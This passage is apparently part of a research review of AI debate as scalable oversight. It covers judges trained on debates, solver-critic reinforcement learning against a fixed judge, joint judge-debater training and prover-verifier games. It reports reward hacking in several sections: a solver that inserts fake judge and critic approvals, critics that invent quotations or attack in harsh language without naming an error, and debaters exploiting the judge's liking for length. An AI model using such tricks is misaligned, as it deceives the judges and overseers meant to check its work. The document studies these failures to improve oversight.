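| Trained on debates, no debate | 93.3% | 6.1% |
| Trained on debates, with debate | 93.4% | 4.4% |

The look-alikes are harmless videos that contain something suspicious, such as an offer of a free gift card. Training on debates raised the judge's accuracy by 11.1 points, but the control in the third row, which was trained without debates, gained 10.4. The difference of 0.7 points is about nine videos out of 1,324. Giving the trained judge a debate to read added 0.1 points, or about one video. With a second model, GLM-4.1V, the judge trained on debates was 1.5 points more accurate than the control, or about 20 videos.

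The debates mainly changed which mistakes the judge made. The Qwen judge with debates called fewer harmless videos scams than the control did, but it detected 85.3% of real scams, compared with the control's 87.4%. The GLM judge with debates made fewer mistakes of both kinds. Neither result suggests that debate would help much on tasks a judge can learn to do alone.

The advantage was clearer when the judges read misleading arguments. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to write arguments for the wrong verdict from real evidence in the videos, then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts changed after it read one. The untrained Qwen judge changed 8.5% of them, the judge trained without debates 12.9%, and the judge trained on debates 2.2%. Training without debates had made the Qwen judge more accurate but easier to mislead. The untrained GLM-4.1V judge changed 57.6%, and training reduced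 this to 12.2% without debates and 4.4% with them.

This suggests the judge got better at weighing arguments, but the experiment has the gap that the grid is meant to fill. GPT-5.5 wrote the misleading arguments in the test, and also wrote some of the debates the judge trained on and the speeches the debaters learned to imitate. It had the correct label when it wrote the misleading arguments, so they may share a style that a judge can learn to discount. The prosecution also always argued for "scam" and spoke first, so the researchers could not swap the sides to check for position bias. Testing the same judges on misleading arguments from a model that had no part in the training would show how much of the resistance is specific to GPT-5.5.

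## What do debaters learn when the judge stays fixed?

A judge that resists one collection of misleading arguments may still fail when debaters train against it, because they can try thousands of speeches and repeat whatever wins. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters against a fixed judge, but they used a small model, gave it two rounds of training and told it which answer to defend. In 2026, two teams used reinforcement learning instead and let the model choose its own answer, so they could measure whether training made it more accurate. Each team's judge was a prompted language model that had not been fine-tuned on debates.

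### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used mathematics problems similar to those of AIME, an American contest for secondary-school students. Software can check the final answers, so the researchers always knew whether an answer was right. One model plays both debaters, with a different prompt for each. It first writes out a solution as the solver, then reads that solution and writes a short critique as the critic. It thinks privately before each turn. The judge sees only the finished text and decides whether the solver's final answer is correct.

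The debater was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out test problems. The solver began slightly below that level and overtook the judge after a little training. The researchers wanted the judge to be weaker than the solver because they think AI companies may well use each generation of models to judge the next.

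They compared debate with two other ways of training the solver. In one, the judge read the solution without a critique, a form of consultancy in which the solver chooses the answer it defends. In the other, software replaced the judge and gave a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the true label and 0 if it didn't. This second method gives a rough upper limit on what training with a judge could achieve.

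The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each debate. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest, so six verdicts for the solver gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Before any penalties, the two rewards add up to 1, which makes this a constant-sum game with the same incentives as a zero-sum one. Averaging the verdicts reduces the effect of the judge's random errors but not of its systematic ones.

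For each problem, the training algorithm picked one turn at random, wrote the earlier turns once, then sampled several versions of the chosen turn and continued the debate from each one to a verdict. It trained only on the chosen turn, so roughly half the training went to solving problems and half to criticising solutions. The researchers also cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, and debate therefore took longer than solver-only training to reach its best accuracy.

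### Measuring whether the judge still works

A rising reward can mean that solutions are improving or that the solver is getting better at persuading the judge. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the true labels throughout training, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The judge accepts TP correct solutions and FP wrong ones, and it rejects TN wrong solutions and FN correct ones. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The invented figures below are for 100 solutions, 70 of them correct.

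| Judge (invented) | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 84% | 0.61 |
| After the solver learns to fool it | 69 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 75% | 0.33 |
| After the critic learns to fool it | 30 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 60% | 0.43 |

Like macro-F1, the MCC is low for a judge that accepts almost everything, as in the second row, and it falls no matter which debater is exploiting the judge. The researchers treated a fall in MCC during training as their sign of judge exploitation, which they call reward hacking.

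### The gain from adding a critic

When the solver trained alone, its reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. Its accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the reward rose less, the MCC held up for much longer, and accuracy stayed close to its peak.

The peak accuracies on held-out problems were 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with true labels. The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between judge-based training and training on the truth:

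(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45.

This percentage is uncertain because Kenton and colleagues ran the true-label training only once, whereas they pooled three runs without a critic and four with a critic. If the true-label run had peaked one point higher, the share would be 37%, and if it had peaked one point lower, the share would be 57%. They put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. A gain of about two points is plausible but small.

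They consider it more important that accuracy stayed at its peak. On a task with no known answers, nobody can measure accuracy to decide when to stop training. A developer training the solver alone would see only a rising reward and would probably continue well past the peak.

The researchers also checked when the debaters stopped improving. The win rate between two copies of the current model can stay flat while both sides get better, so the researchers had each debater play against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The critic improved for roughly the first 25% of training and the solver for about 40%, and accuracy levelled off at around the same point as the solver. There was no clear sign that the debaters cycled through strategies that beat one another in turn.

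### How the solver fooled the judge

Without a critic, the solver learned to impersonate the other participants by adding remarks to its solution in the voice of the judge, or of a critic who had found nothing wrong. About 90% of solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%.

One published example is a puzzle about a boss who places nine numbered letters on top of a secretary's pile, one at a time, while the secretary types whichever letter is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the solver must count the possible typing orders after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 always arrives right after lunch and is typed first, so the order depends only on whether each of letters 1 to 7 was typed before lunch, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But letter 9 could arrive later in the afternoon, or the secretary could have typed it in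 the morning, and counting these cases gives 704. The solver then added comments from an imaginary critic who found no flaws and an imaginary judge who found the logic clean. The real judge repeated the solver's reasoning and accepted the answer.

The judge's parameters stayed fixed, but its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 over the training run and became more superficial, because the solutions it read had changed.

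These tricks also seem to spread easily from one problem to another. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model trained on true labels did much better on the problems it had practised than on new ones. For the solver trained against the judge, this gap widened only a little. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach the solver a trick that it uses everywhere.

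With a critic present, the solver did not develop these forms of cheating, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The judge went through the solution and the critique step by step. In one example, the solver had to minimise a product of two expressions and assumed that one of them could reach the lowest value allowed by a necessary condition. The critic briefly explained that no three positive numbers produce that value, because the equation they would have to satisfy has only one real solution at that value. The judge checked the claim and ruled against the solver.

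### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early experiments without a length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. A critic that always wins also stops the solver from learning, since correct and wrong solutions both earn zero reward.

The researchers responded with limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, and a penalty that grew with every word over the limit. Accuracy was similar with all three limits. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and occasionally dominated the debate. Kenton and colleagues think debate training with current models will probably teach debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. However, a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error clearly.

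The critic's instructions had much less effect than its reward. The main prompt told it to be an honest broker and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it almost never conceded, because conceding earns nothing when the judge agrees. Another prompt told the critic to present the strongest evidence against the solution, and training produced the same behaviour. With both prompts, the critic pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but also quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight verdicts but rarely a majority.

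When the researchers instructed the solver to give convincing wrong answers, it obeyed at first, and in one case wrote in its visible solution that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. After about 20% of the training steps it was ignoring the instruction, and its peak accuracy was similar to that of a normally prompted solver. The researchers call this a mild test, because a goal that comes from a prompt is probably easier to remove than one a model has learned.

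A weaker judge made it easier for the critic to be dishonest. When the researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic regularly invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The automatic quotation check from hidden-passage debates would catch the invented quotations, but this experiment did not use one. When the solver could give a rebuttal, accuracy with the weakened judge nearly matched accuracy with the standard judge and no rebuttal. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but fell at about the same rate, so the researchers suspect that accuracy depends more on how fast MCC falls than on where it starts.

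### A critic that knows the truth but cannot convince the judge

The critic's reward levelled off early, so Kenton and colleagues tested whether the critic could do better with access to the truth. They kept the solver fixed and trained only the critic, in two versions. In one, the critic said whether the solution was correct and was rewarded for being right. It learned to do this reasonably well, including on new problems. In the other, the critic was rewarded when the judge reached the true verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. This critic improved only slowly.

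The critic could therefore recognise wrong solutions but had trouble convincing the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may be too hard to persuade, but they have not tested either explanation. If the second is right, the judge is the limit and a better critic would not help much. This could partly explain why debate fell short of the accuracy reached with true labels.

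### Better solutions from a judge that rejects them

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a similar concurrent experiment, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the judge was usually the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and the problems came from MATH, an older competition dataset.

The solver's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the small judge, debate did better than training the solver alone and worse than training on true labels, although this result comes from a single random seed. But the judge's verdicts got worse. In four-turn debates, where the critic spoke last, they deteriorated sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language without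 identifying an error. In the four-turn debates, it would even agree with the solution at first, then attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly when the Qwen model itself was the judge.

Solutions improve even though the judge rejects many good ones, because reinforcement learning compares the solver's attempts with one another. Suppose that, after hearing the critic, the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. A correct solution then gets four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training favours correct solutions. The critic's baseless attacks lower the reward for every solution. When the solver uses a trick to exploit the judge, the extra reward goes to the solutions that contain the trick, which harms accuracy much more.

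In both experiments, a single model gives the opening answer and plays the critic. Training that makes the critic bluff therefore also changes the model that people would later use, even though a finished system would only give its opening answer. Neither experiment measured whether the bluffing carries over to the model's other behaviour.

### Why the two experiments came out differently

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to task difficulty. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge solutions to them well. They think the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens for this reason, which made it artificially weaker. In their own experiment, the model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions.

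Task difficulty plausibly affects the critic's incentives. If 90% of solutions are correct, the critic can point to a real error in only one debate out of ten, and has to mislead the judge to win the rest. If 65% are correct, it can find a real error in about a third of debates, so honest criticism earns it more reward. That fraction shrinks as the solver improves, so even a hard task may only delay the problem.

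The experiments also differ in other ways that could explain as much. The Qwen critic could write up to 768 tokens (over 500 words), while the Gemini critic was limited to 150 words. The Qwen critic also spoke last, even in the four-turn version, whereas the Gemini debates ended with a rebuttal from the solver. The judges were different models as well. The preliminary Gemini runs suggest that the word limit was important, because the critic dominated on the harder problems too until the researchers restricted its length. Varying the difficulty and the word limit separately would show how much each contributes.

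### Does the critic need training at all?

An untrained critic can't learn to exploit the judge, so it would be useful to know how much is lost by not training it. Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* studied this with best-of-N sampling, which keeps the most convincing of several attempts instead of training a model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker model, read each debate and estimated the probability that the solution was correct. Arcadia then calculated which solutions would win as N increased for the solver, the critic or both. Calls to the debater model cost about $500 per question.

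The invented numbers below show how a critic can correct the judge's choice between two solutions.

| Solution (invented) | Judge's score without a critic | With an average critique | With the strongest critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but plausible | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Correct | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Without a critic, the solver's best option is the wrong solution. An average critique is enough to put the correct solution ahead. The strongest critique widens the gap but doesn't change which solution wins, so optimising the critic would gain nothing here.

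The 28 questions covered programming problems, formal proofs and visual puzzles. On programming problems with no critic, choosing among more solutions raised the share that the judge accepted but lowered the share that were correct. Adding an unoptimised critic removed this effect on programming problems and reduced it on proofs. Picking the strongest of ten critiques made almost no further difference to accuracy on any of the three. A rebuttal helped on programming problems and puzzles but hurt on proofs, where letting the solver think for longer worked better.

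Arcadia Alignment does not treat this as proof that critic training is useless. The method cannot detect small gains, and its estimates get noisier as the critic is optimised because they come to depend on a few extreme critiques. According to a follow-up comment under the post, averaging the judge's score over several critiques of the same solution helped a lot, while selecting the strongest critique added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

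On five of the ten programming problems, a stronger critic did help, usually because it found a specific input on which the program failed. One of these problems also shows how easily the judge accepts a wrong calculation. The program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree. For a tree with a centre and two branches of length one, the formula gives 6. A weak critique wrongly calculated the same value, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A strong critique said the true value was 4, so the formula was wrong, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero. The true value is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first end and on average four more to reach the other. Optimisation had selected a confident counterexample with the wrong value, and the judge did not check the arithmetic.

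Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that the critic must train alongside the solver. In preliminary runs without this joint training, results were about the same as with no critic or worse, though the paper doesn't report figures. The two findings may be compatible, because picking the best of ten or twenty attempts optimizes far less than a long training run. It also treats each question separately, so it can't discover a trick that works on all of them, such as impersonating the judge. A fixed critic might be enough at first and then fail once the solver has learned what the critic overlooks.

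### What a fixed judge leaves unsolved

Debate slowed the judge's decline in the Gemini experiment, but the training did not improve the judge. Its preference for length remained at the end, and the word limit only kept the critic from exploiting it. The researchers could add the limit because they had noticed the problem in early runs. Each further weakness would need its own rule, and harsh language or invented errors are harder to limit than length.

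Researchers may be able to look for some of these weaknesses in advance. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, report that researchers can predict which flaw a model will exploit first by multiplying how often the untrained model produces each pattern by how often the judge accepts it. But this works only for patterns that someone has thought to test.

Detecting exploitation during training is harder still. Both experiments used mathematics, where the researchers could check every verdict against a known answer and see when the judge was wrong. The tasks for which people want debate, such as open-ended research or questions of value, have no labels for calculating an MCC. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble there, since persuasive or flattering arguments are harder to tell from sound ones when no final answer can be checked. Updating the judge on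 the debaters' newest arguments could remedy exploitation, but someone would first have to supply correct verdicts on them.

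## What happened when judge and debaters were trained together?

Researchers can supply those verdicts by training on questions whose answers they already know. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a judge on the correct answers to some of the debates it was scoring while training the debaters to win them. It is still the main published case of training a debate judge and debaters together.

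The experiment tested part of a plan that Sam Bowman and Tamera Lanham had drafted for Anthropic and New York University. The plan sets no rules of argument. The debaters learn what convinces the judge, and the judge learns which kinds of argument tend to lead it to the right answer. The plan also lets the judge leave a debate undecided, but Radhakrishnan dropped this option for simplicity.

He used hidden-passage debates on QuALITY questions with two answer options, with 500 randomly chosen questions for validation and the other 1,586 for training. All the models started as fine-tuned versions of Claude 2. In each debate, each side wrote one argument without seeing the other's. Anthropic had previously tried debates with several rounds, but the models ignored their opponents' arguments and lost coherence. The debaters were therefore asked to answer the most obvious objections in advance.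 They could quote as much of the story as they liked, and the amount they quoted stayed roughly constant during training, whereas Arnesen and colleagues' debater later learned to quote far more.

### One step of the training loop

At each step, the program draws a question, and one debater model writes an argument for each answer. The judge reads both arguments and produces a logit for "A" and one for "B", which are the raw scores a language model gives tokens before converting them into probabilities. Each argument's reward is the logit for its own answer minus the logit for the other answer.

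Suppose the judge gives "A" a logit of 1.2 and "B" a logit of 0.4, so its probability for A is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or 0.69. The argument for A gets a reward of +0.8 and the argument for B gets −0.8, whichever answer is correct. Proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move a model, then makes the first argument more likely and the second less likely.

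The judge also learns on a random share of the questions, through supervised fine-tuning on the letter of the correct answer. If the correct answer is B, the judge's loss is −ln 0.31 = 1.17, and the update lowers the logit for "A" relative to "B". If the same two arguments then produced logits of 0.9 for "A" and 0.7 for "B", the unchanged argument for A would earn +0.2, a quarter of its previous reward.

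The difference between the logits is the judge's log-odds, which have no upper limit. Moving the judge from 50% to 69% confidence raises the reward by 0.8, and moving it from 95% to 98% raises it by 0.95. Debaters therefore keep gaining reward by making a nearly certain judge more certain. Arnesen and colleagues later got better results by using the judge's confidence itself as the reward. Radhakrishnan's first version added a reward from a preference model, which predicts what people like in a response, but further runs without it gave similar results.

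The loop trains a blind judge too, on the same questions and labels but without the arguments.

### What the judge gained

| Training step | Judge's accuracy | Blind judge's accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 |

These are scores on the 500 validation questions. The blind judge starts surprisingly high, since Khan and colleagues' blind models did no better than guessing. Claude 2 could evidently answer about two thirds of these questions correctly from the options alone, or from memory of some of the stories. Training did not improve its score, because it learned the answers to the training questions, which did not help on the new ones. The other judge is therefore unlikely to have improved by spotting hints in the answer options or by memorising answers.

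Comparison with the blind judge does not rule out every leak, however. The data was split randomly by question, which probably put some stories in both the training and test sets, and only the judge that reads debates could have learned their plots from the quotations. Fifty training steps may be too few for this to matter much, but splitting the data by story would have ruled out this leak.

The 4.6-point gain amounts to 23 questions out of 500. If the two scores came from separate samples of 500 questions, their standard errors would be about 2.0 and 1.9 points, and the standard error of the difference would be

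√(0.731 × 0.269/500 + 0.777 × 0.223/500) = 0.027,

or 2.7 points. The gain is then 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but could be chance. Both judges answered the same questions, though, so the true error is probably smaller. How much smaller depends on how many verdicts changed. If 45 went from wrong to right and 22 from right to wrong, the standard error is 1.6 points. If 90 and 67 did, it is 2.5. Radhakrishnan gives only the totals, and apparently from one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown as well.

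The debaters improved at the same time. In the 2023 talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman put their gain at about 100 Elo points, which means the later debater should beat the earlier one in 64% of debates. Radhakrishnan also read about 30 debates without knowing which version had written them, and thought the debater was getting better at finding the best evidence for its side. The published examples are still uneven. In one, the strongest debater quotes the same line of laughter twice, as if it came from two different scenes, to support the claim that a character is amused.

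Bowman concluded that the system had become better at finding the truth even as the dishonest debater became more effective. This describes the scores fairly, but almost all of the improvement came from the judge.

### A better judge or better debaters?

Each accuracy figure in the table is an average over self-play debates by the same set of debaters, taken from different points in training and with different amounts of best-of-N sampling. Only the judge differs between rows, so the 4.6-point difference is due to the judge. Radhakrishnan also plotted each judge's accuracy against the debaters' Elo ratings to see what the debaters contributed. He had hoped that accuracy would rise with the debaters' skill, especially for the most trained judge. He found no strong effect, and suspected that the models of the time were not capable enough to show one.

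Arnesen and colleagues ran the opposite comparison, keeping one judge and varying the debaters, and found a 4-point gain. The two gains are similar in size but come from different sources, as an invented example shows.

| Invented accuracies | Judge at step 0 | Judge at step 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Debater at step 0 | 73% | 77% |
| Debater at step 50 | 73% | 79% |

The first column compares the two debaters under the same judge, which is the kind of measurement Arnesen and colleagues made, and accuracy is no higher with the stronger debater. Comparing the column averages, as Radhakrishnan did, gives a gain of 5 points, from 73% to 78%. Comparing only the start and end of training would give 6 points. Training the judge raises accuracy by 4 points with the first debater and 6 with the second. The extra 2 points could mean that the later debater presents better evidence and only a trained judge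 uses it, or that the judge has learned the habits of the debater it trained with. These accuracies cannot distinguish the two explanations, because both debaters come from the same run.

Radhakrishnan tested the judge on new questions, but every argument came from a version of the debater that the judge had trained with, which weakens the test.

Radhakrishnan's best evidence for better judgement comes from debates between unequal opponents. When the debater arguing for the wrong answer has the higher Elo rating, a judge swayed by skill will side with it, while an ideal judge would still choose the correct answer. All of his judges lost a good deal of accuracy as the gap in skill grew, but the judge from step 50 lost notably less. A debate judge should resist a skilled liar, though this one had seen that liar's tactics along with the correct answers.

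One tactic from earlier runs shows how narrow such learning can be. Before Radhakrishnan began training the judge in parallel, the debater found a style of argument that the judge liked. When defending a wrong answer, it would first admit that the other answer looked correct at first glance, then claim that a closer look favoured its own. Training the judge removed the problem. A judge trained on correct answers can easily learn that this opening is a bad sign. If the debater uses it in 60% of its arguments for wrong answers and 10% of those for right answers, a judge that sees it should multiply its odds that the side is wrong by six. As with a judge that looks for concessions, the gain lasts only until the debater drops the habit.

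Other lessons the judge learns might last longer. In one published debate about where a man named Dan took a visitor, the correct answer is a prison. The debater defending that answer quotes the decisive passage, in which their machine passes through a barred door, but the software tags the quotation as unverified. The quotation was probably genuine apart from a small slip, since the checker was strict about exact wording. A judge that obeyed the tag would disregard the quotation and lean towards the wrong answer. Training on correct answers could teach the judge that honest debaters sometimes misquote, but it could also make the judge too trusting, which a debater under pressure to win might exploit.

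The experiment also lacks a control judge trained separately from the debaters. Radhakrishnan could have fine-tuned a second judge on the same number of debates by the starting debater, then tested it on debates by the later versions of the debater. If that judge also reached about 78%, joint training would have added nothing to the judge's accuracy beyond ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Joint training might still be worthwhile because it stopped the debaters from relying on the stylistic formula.

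### A reward that changes during training

When the judge is trained together with the debaters, the expected reward for the same pair of arguments changes during training, whereas a fixed judge would keep it constant. The changing reward makes the results harder to interpret and the training less predictable.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that if both debaters already know how the judge decides, the debater who proposes an answer does best by always proposing the true one, with arguments nobody can refute. This result is of limited help in practice because real debaters have to use the judge's verdicts to learn what convinces it, and in joint training the judge keeps changing as they learn.

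One possible result is that the two sides chase each other in circles. As a simplified example, let x be how much more often the debater uses some verbal trick for wrong answers than for right ones, where its use stays constant. Let w be how much the judge favours the trick. The harm to the judge's accuracy is proportional to wx. The debater moves x in the direction that increases the harm, and the judge moves w in the direction that reduces it:

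x(next) = x + 0.5w and w(next) = w − 0.5x.

| Step | Debater's use of the trick for wrong answers (x) | Judge's liking for it (w) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.50 | −0.44 |
| 8 | −1.31 | −2.06 |
| 12 | −2.51 | 2.87 |

At step 4 the debater relies on the trick, and the judge has begun to count it against an answer. By step 8 the debater avoids the trick when defending wrong answers, so the trick now marks right answers, but the judge counts it against them more heavily than ever. By step 12 the judge favors the trick again, and the debater will start to bring it back. The swings grow by about 12% per step. Smaller steps slow the growth but don't stop it, and both models keep updating without improving. Actual training has many features that could damp such cycles, and Radhakrishnan reports no cycles in his 50 steps.

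The cycle depends on each side reacting only to the other's current behaviour. Suppose instead that the judge anticipates the debater's response, and that x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. For any w, the debater will choose the x that does the most harm, and that harm is |w|. The judge's best choice is w = 0, so it should ignore the trick rather than learn to distrust it.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy and the others respond to it. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) prove in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that for a related protocol, in which one untrusted model tries to convince a weaker judge, the reliable proof systems are exactly the approximate equilibria where the judge commits first. Training can approach such an equilibrium by updating the judge much more slowly than the debaters, which gives them time to find its weaknesses before it changes. The judge's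 update also has to include a term for how the debaters will react. Computing that term exactly is impractical for large models, and approximations that need less compute may not converge. Even the exact method is guaranteed to converge only if training starts near an equilibrium.

How quickly the judge is updated relative to the debaters probably affects how it learns to judge. A judge that learns quickly keeps adjusting to its current debaters, and may learn more about their particular habits than about judging. If it learns slowly, it has to rely on habits that still work as the debaters adapt. Nobody seems to have compared different relative speeds in debates between language models.

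Training is also harder to monitor. In self-play the two debaters' rewards always sum to zero, so their average can't be used to measure progress. The judge's accuracy on new debates can fall because the judge is getting worse or because the debaters are getting better at misleading it. Elo ratings from step 10 and step 50 are comparable only if the same judge decided the debates. Kenton and colleagues could test for cycles by matching each debater with earlier and later opponents, but only because their judge stayed the same.

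The remedy is to save copies of both models during training and test every judge on every debater. Radhakrishnan did this for three versions of the judge, so we can separate the judge's improvement from the debaters'. Testing on old debaters matters as much as testing on new ones, because it shows whether the judge has lost its resistance to a trick.

### Other attempts at joint training

Few researchers have repeated the experiment. An overview by Carro and colleagues from October 2026 lists three later projects that trained debaters, and all three kept the judge fixed. Wang and colleagues trained both a debater and a judge on scam videos, but in stages. They first fine-tuned the debater on arguments that an untrained judge had found especially misleading, then froze it and trained the judge on its debates, so the debater could not adapt to the improved judge.

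Hammond and Adam-Day trained the judge and debaters together, with debate as one of several protocols. They call the judge a verifier and the debaters provers, after a family of games described in the next section. In a warm-up task, small neural networks had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points were the same graph drawn differently. The debate judge did not improve. This is weak evidence about debate in words, because the puzzle has a simple solution in which the judge picks a point in one graph and asks for its match in the other, and that strategy is harder to learn with two competing debaters.

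Their second task is closer to the intended uses of debate. GPT-4o models argued about whether a Python program met its specification, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini judged. For each programming problem, the researchers took two human solutions and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one of them, typically by changing about seven characters. They trained both the arguing models and the judge for eight rounds of expert iteration, in which a model learns to imitate its own successful attempts. Every protocol was then modestly more accurate than a judge trained alone. Protocols in which the judge can question one or more provers gained the most, around 11%, and debate gained less.

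Joint training also had a problem unrelated to persuasion. The debate judge rejected too many correct programs, and training made this worse because the fine-tuning data included only the debates it had judged correctly. If the judge accepted 30% of 50 correct programs and rejected 90% of 50 buggy ones, the data would include 15 acceptances and 45 rejections. Three quarters of the examples would then teach it to reject, although half of the programs were correct.

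Hammond and Adam-Day fixed this by replacing the judge's verdict with the true label in a gradually changing share of the debates. The debate judge stopped rejecting nearly everything. It also got fewer programs wrong in all ten attempts, a measure on which debate did particularly well. But the judge trained alone improved too, and its average accuracy rose much more than that of the protocols with provers. So some of the earlier advantage of debate and the other protocols came from a poorly trained baseline. The same could happen in any joint training experiment whose control learns from less informative data, though Radhakrishnan avoided it by training his blind judge on the same labels.

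*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes a newer attempt that failed to get started. It trained a version of debate in which a prover breaks a claim into smaller claims and an estimator assigns each a probability. The prover then picks one to break down further, ideally the one the estimator has most wrong, and repeats this until a stronger model can check what is left. The estimator is technically a player, since the stronger model makes the final decision, but like a debate judge it has to learn which claims to believe. The estimator was trained after every iteration on the squared error of its probabilities, while the prover was trained with reinforcement learning every fifth iteration. Hammond and Adam-Day's theory recommends the reverse order for a judge.

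Neither side learned reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with its probabilities often close to 0.5 even though it could read the story. The prover's behaviour barely changed during training, and it often broke a claim into parts that had little to do with it. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and how gradient-based training works, and say that scale alone does not explain it. Their evidence doesn't establish this. Most of the work used a model with 1 billion parameters, the debates were shallow, and the rewards were noisy. A run with an 8-billion-parameter model took four days for 120 iterations and did no better, but that model is still small. Since the prover barely changed, the experiment could not show what happens when two capable learners adapt to each other.

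Their practical advice is still sound. They suggest training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, freezing it while the prover learns, and only then training both together, with many estimator updates for each prover update. That order would show at which stage the learning breaks down, which their own design could not.

Updating the judge has worked better outside debate. *Cooper* (2025) trains a model and the reward model that scores it in the same run, and reports less exploitation than with a fixed reward model. It uses rules that are rarely wrong when they mark an answer correct, so the reward model does not have to learn from its own judgments.

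Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, did without correct answers. One model invents difficult tasks, a second solves them, and a judge scores the solutions. In each iteration the three take turns learning while the others stay frozen. The judge learns from pairs of responses in which one should be better because of how the models produced it. The solver's answer counts as better than the task inventor's, because only the solver has practised answering. An answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts counts as better than one written in a single attempt. The judge's loss for a pair is

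−ln σ(J(better) − J(worse)),

where J is its score and σ turns the difference into a probability. If the judge gives the supposedly better answer 0.5 and the other 0.9, the loss is −ln σ(−0.4) = 0.91, and training pushes the two scores the other way.

Models trained with this judge kept improving for at least ten iterations, while those trained with two comparison methods got worse after two. The average gain over those methods was 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 on open-ended ones. Updating the judge also produced better models overall than keeping it frozen. This is the clearest evidence that updating a judge can keep training useful for longer, but the game differs from debate. The task inventor tries to make problems hard, and nobody is rewarded for arguing that a bad answer is good. The labels are also only presumed right, so the judge learns to prefer the solver's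 answer even when it is worse than the inventor's. The judge might also learn to recognise the solver's style instead of the quality of its answers.

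## Does practice against misleading arguments make a judge harder to fool?

Unlike J-Zero, prover-verifier games include a model that, like a dishonest debater, earns a reward for passing off a wrong answer as right. A verifier decides whether a claim is true, and a prover that knows more than the verifier tries to convince it. These verifiers are the models most similar to a debate judge that trains alongside its debaters, and researchers have tested whether practice makes a model harder to fool far more thoroughly on verifiers than on such judges.

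### The prover-verifier game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the prover-verifier game for yes-or-no questions. The verifier's loss is the cross-entropy on the correct answer, as it is for a debate judge trained on gold labels. The prover's loss is the cross-entropy on "yes", even when the correct answer is "no". The prover therefore has an incentive to give honest evidence when the answer is "yes" and to deceive when it is "no". A verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it of a true "yes", and sound if no prover can convince it of a false one.

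In one experiment, a verifier must decide whether an image of 100 red and blue squares contains a blue plus sign. The verifier can process only part of the image, so a prover sends it a position to check. After training, the prover sends the position of the blue plus if there is one, and the verifier checks that spot and answers yes. If there is none, the prover sends the position of the most convincing patch it can find, and the verifier checks it and answers no.

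### Why it matters who commits first

The two networks could also have settled on a useless protocol. The outcome depends on the order in which the players fix their strategies, and on whether the verifier has received the particular question when it fixes its own. Anil and colleagues examined eight possible orders, and only three allow a reliable protocol to be a stable outcome.

| Order | What happens |
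|---|---|
| The prover commits, then the verifier, then the question arrives | The prover does best by telling the verifier nothing useful |
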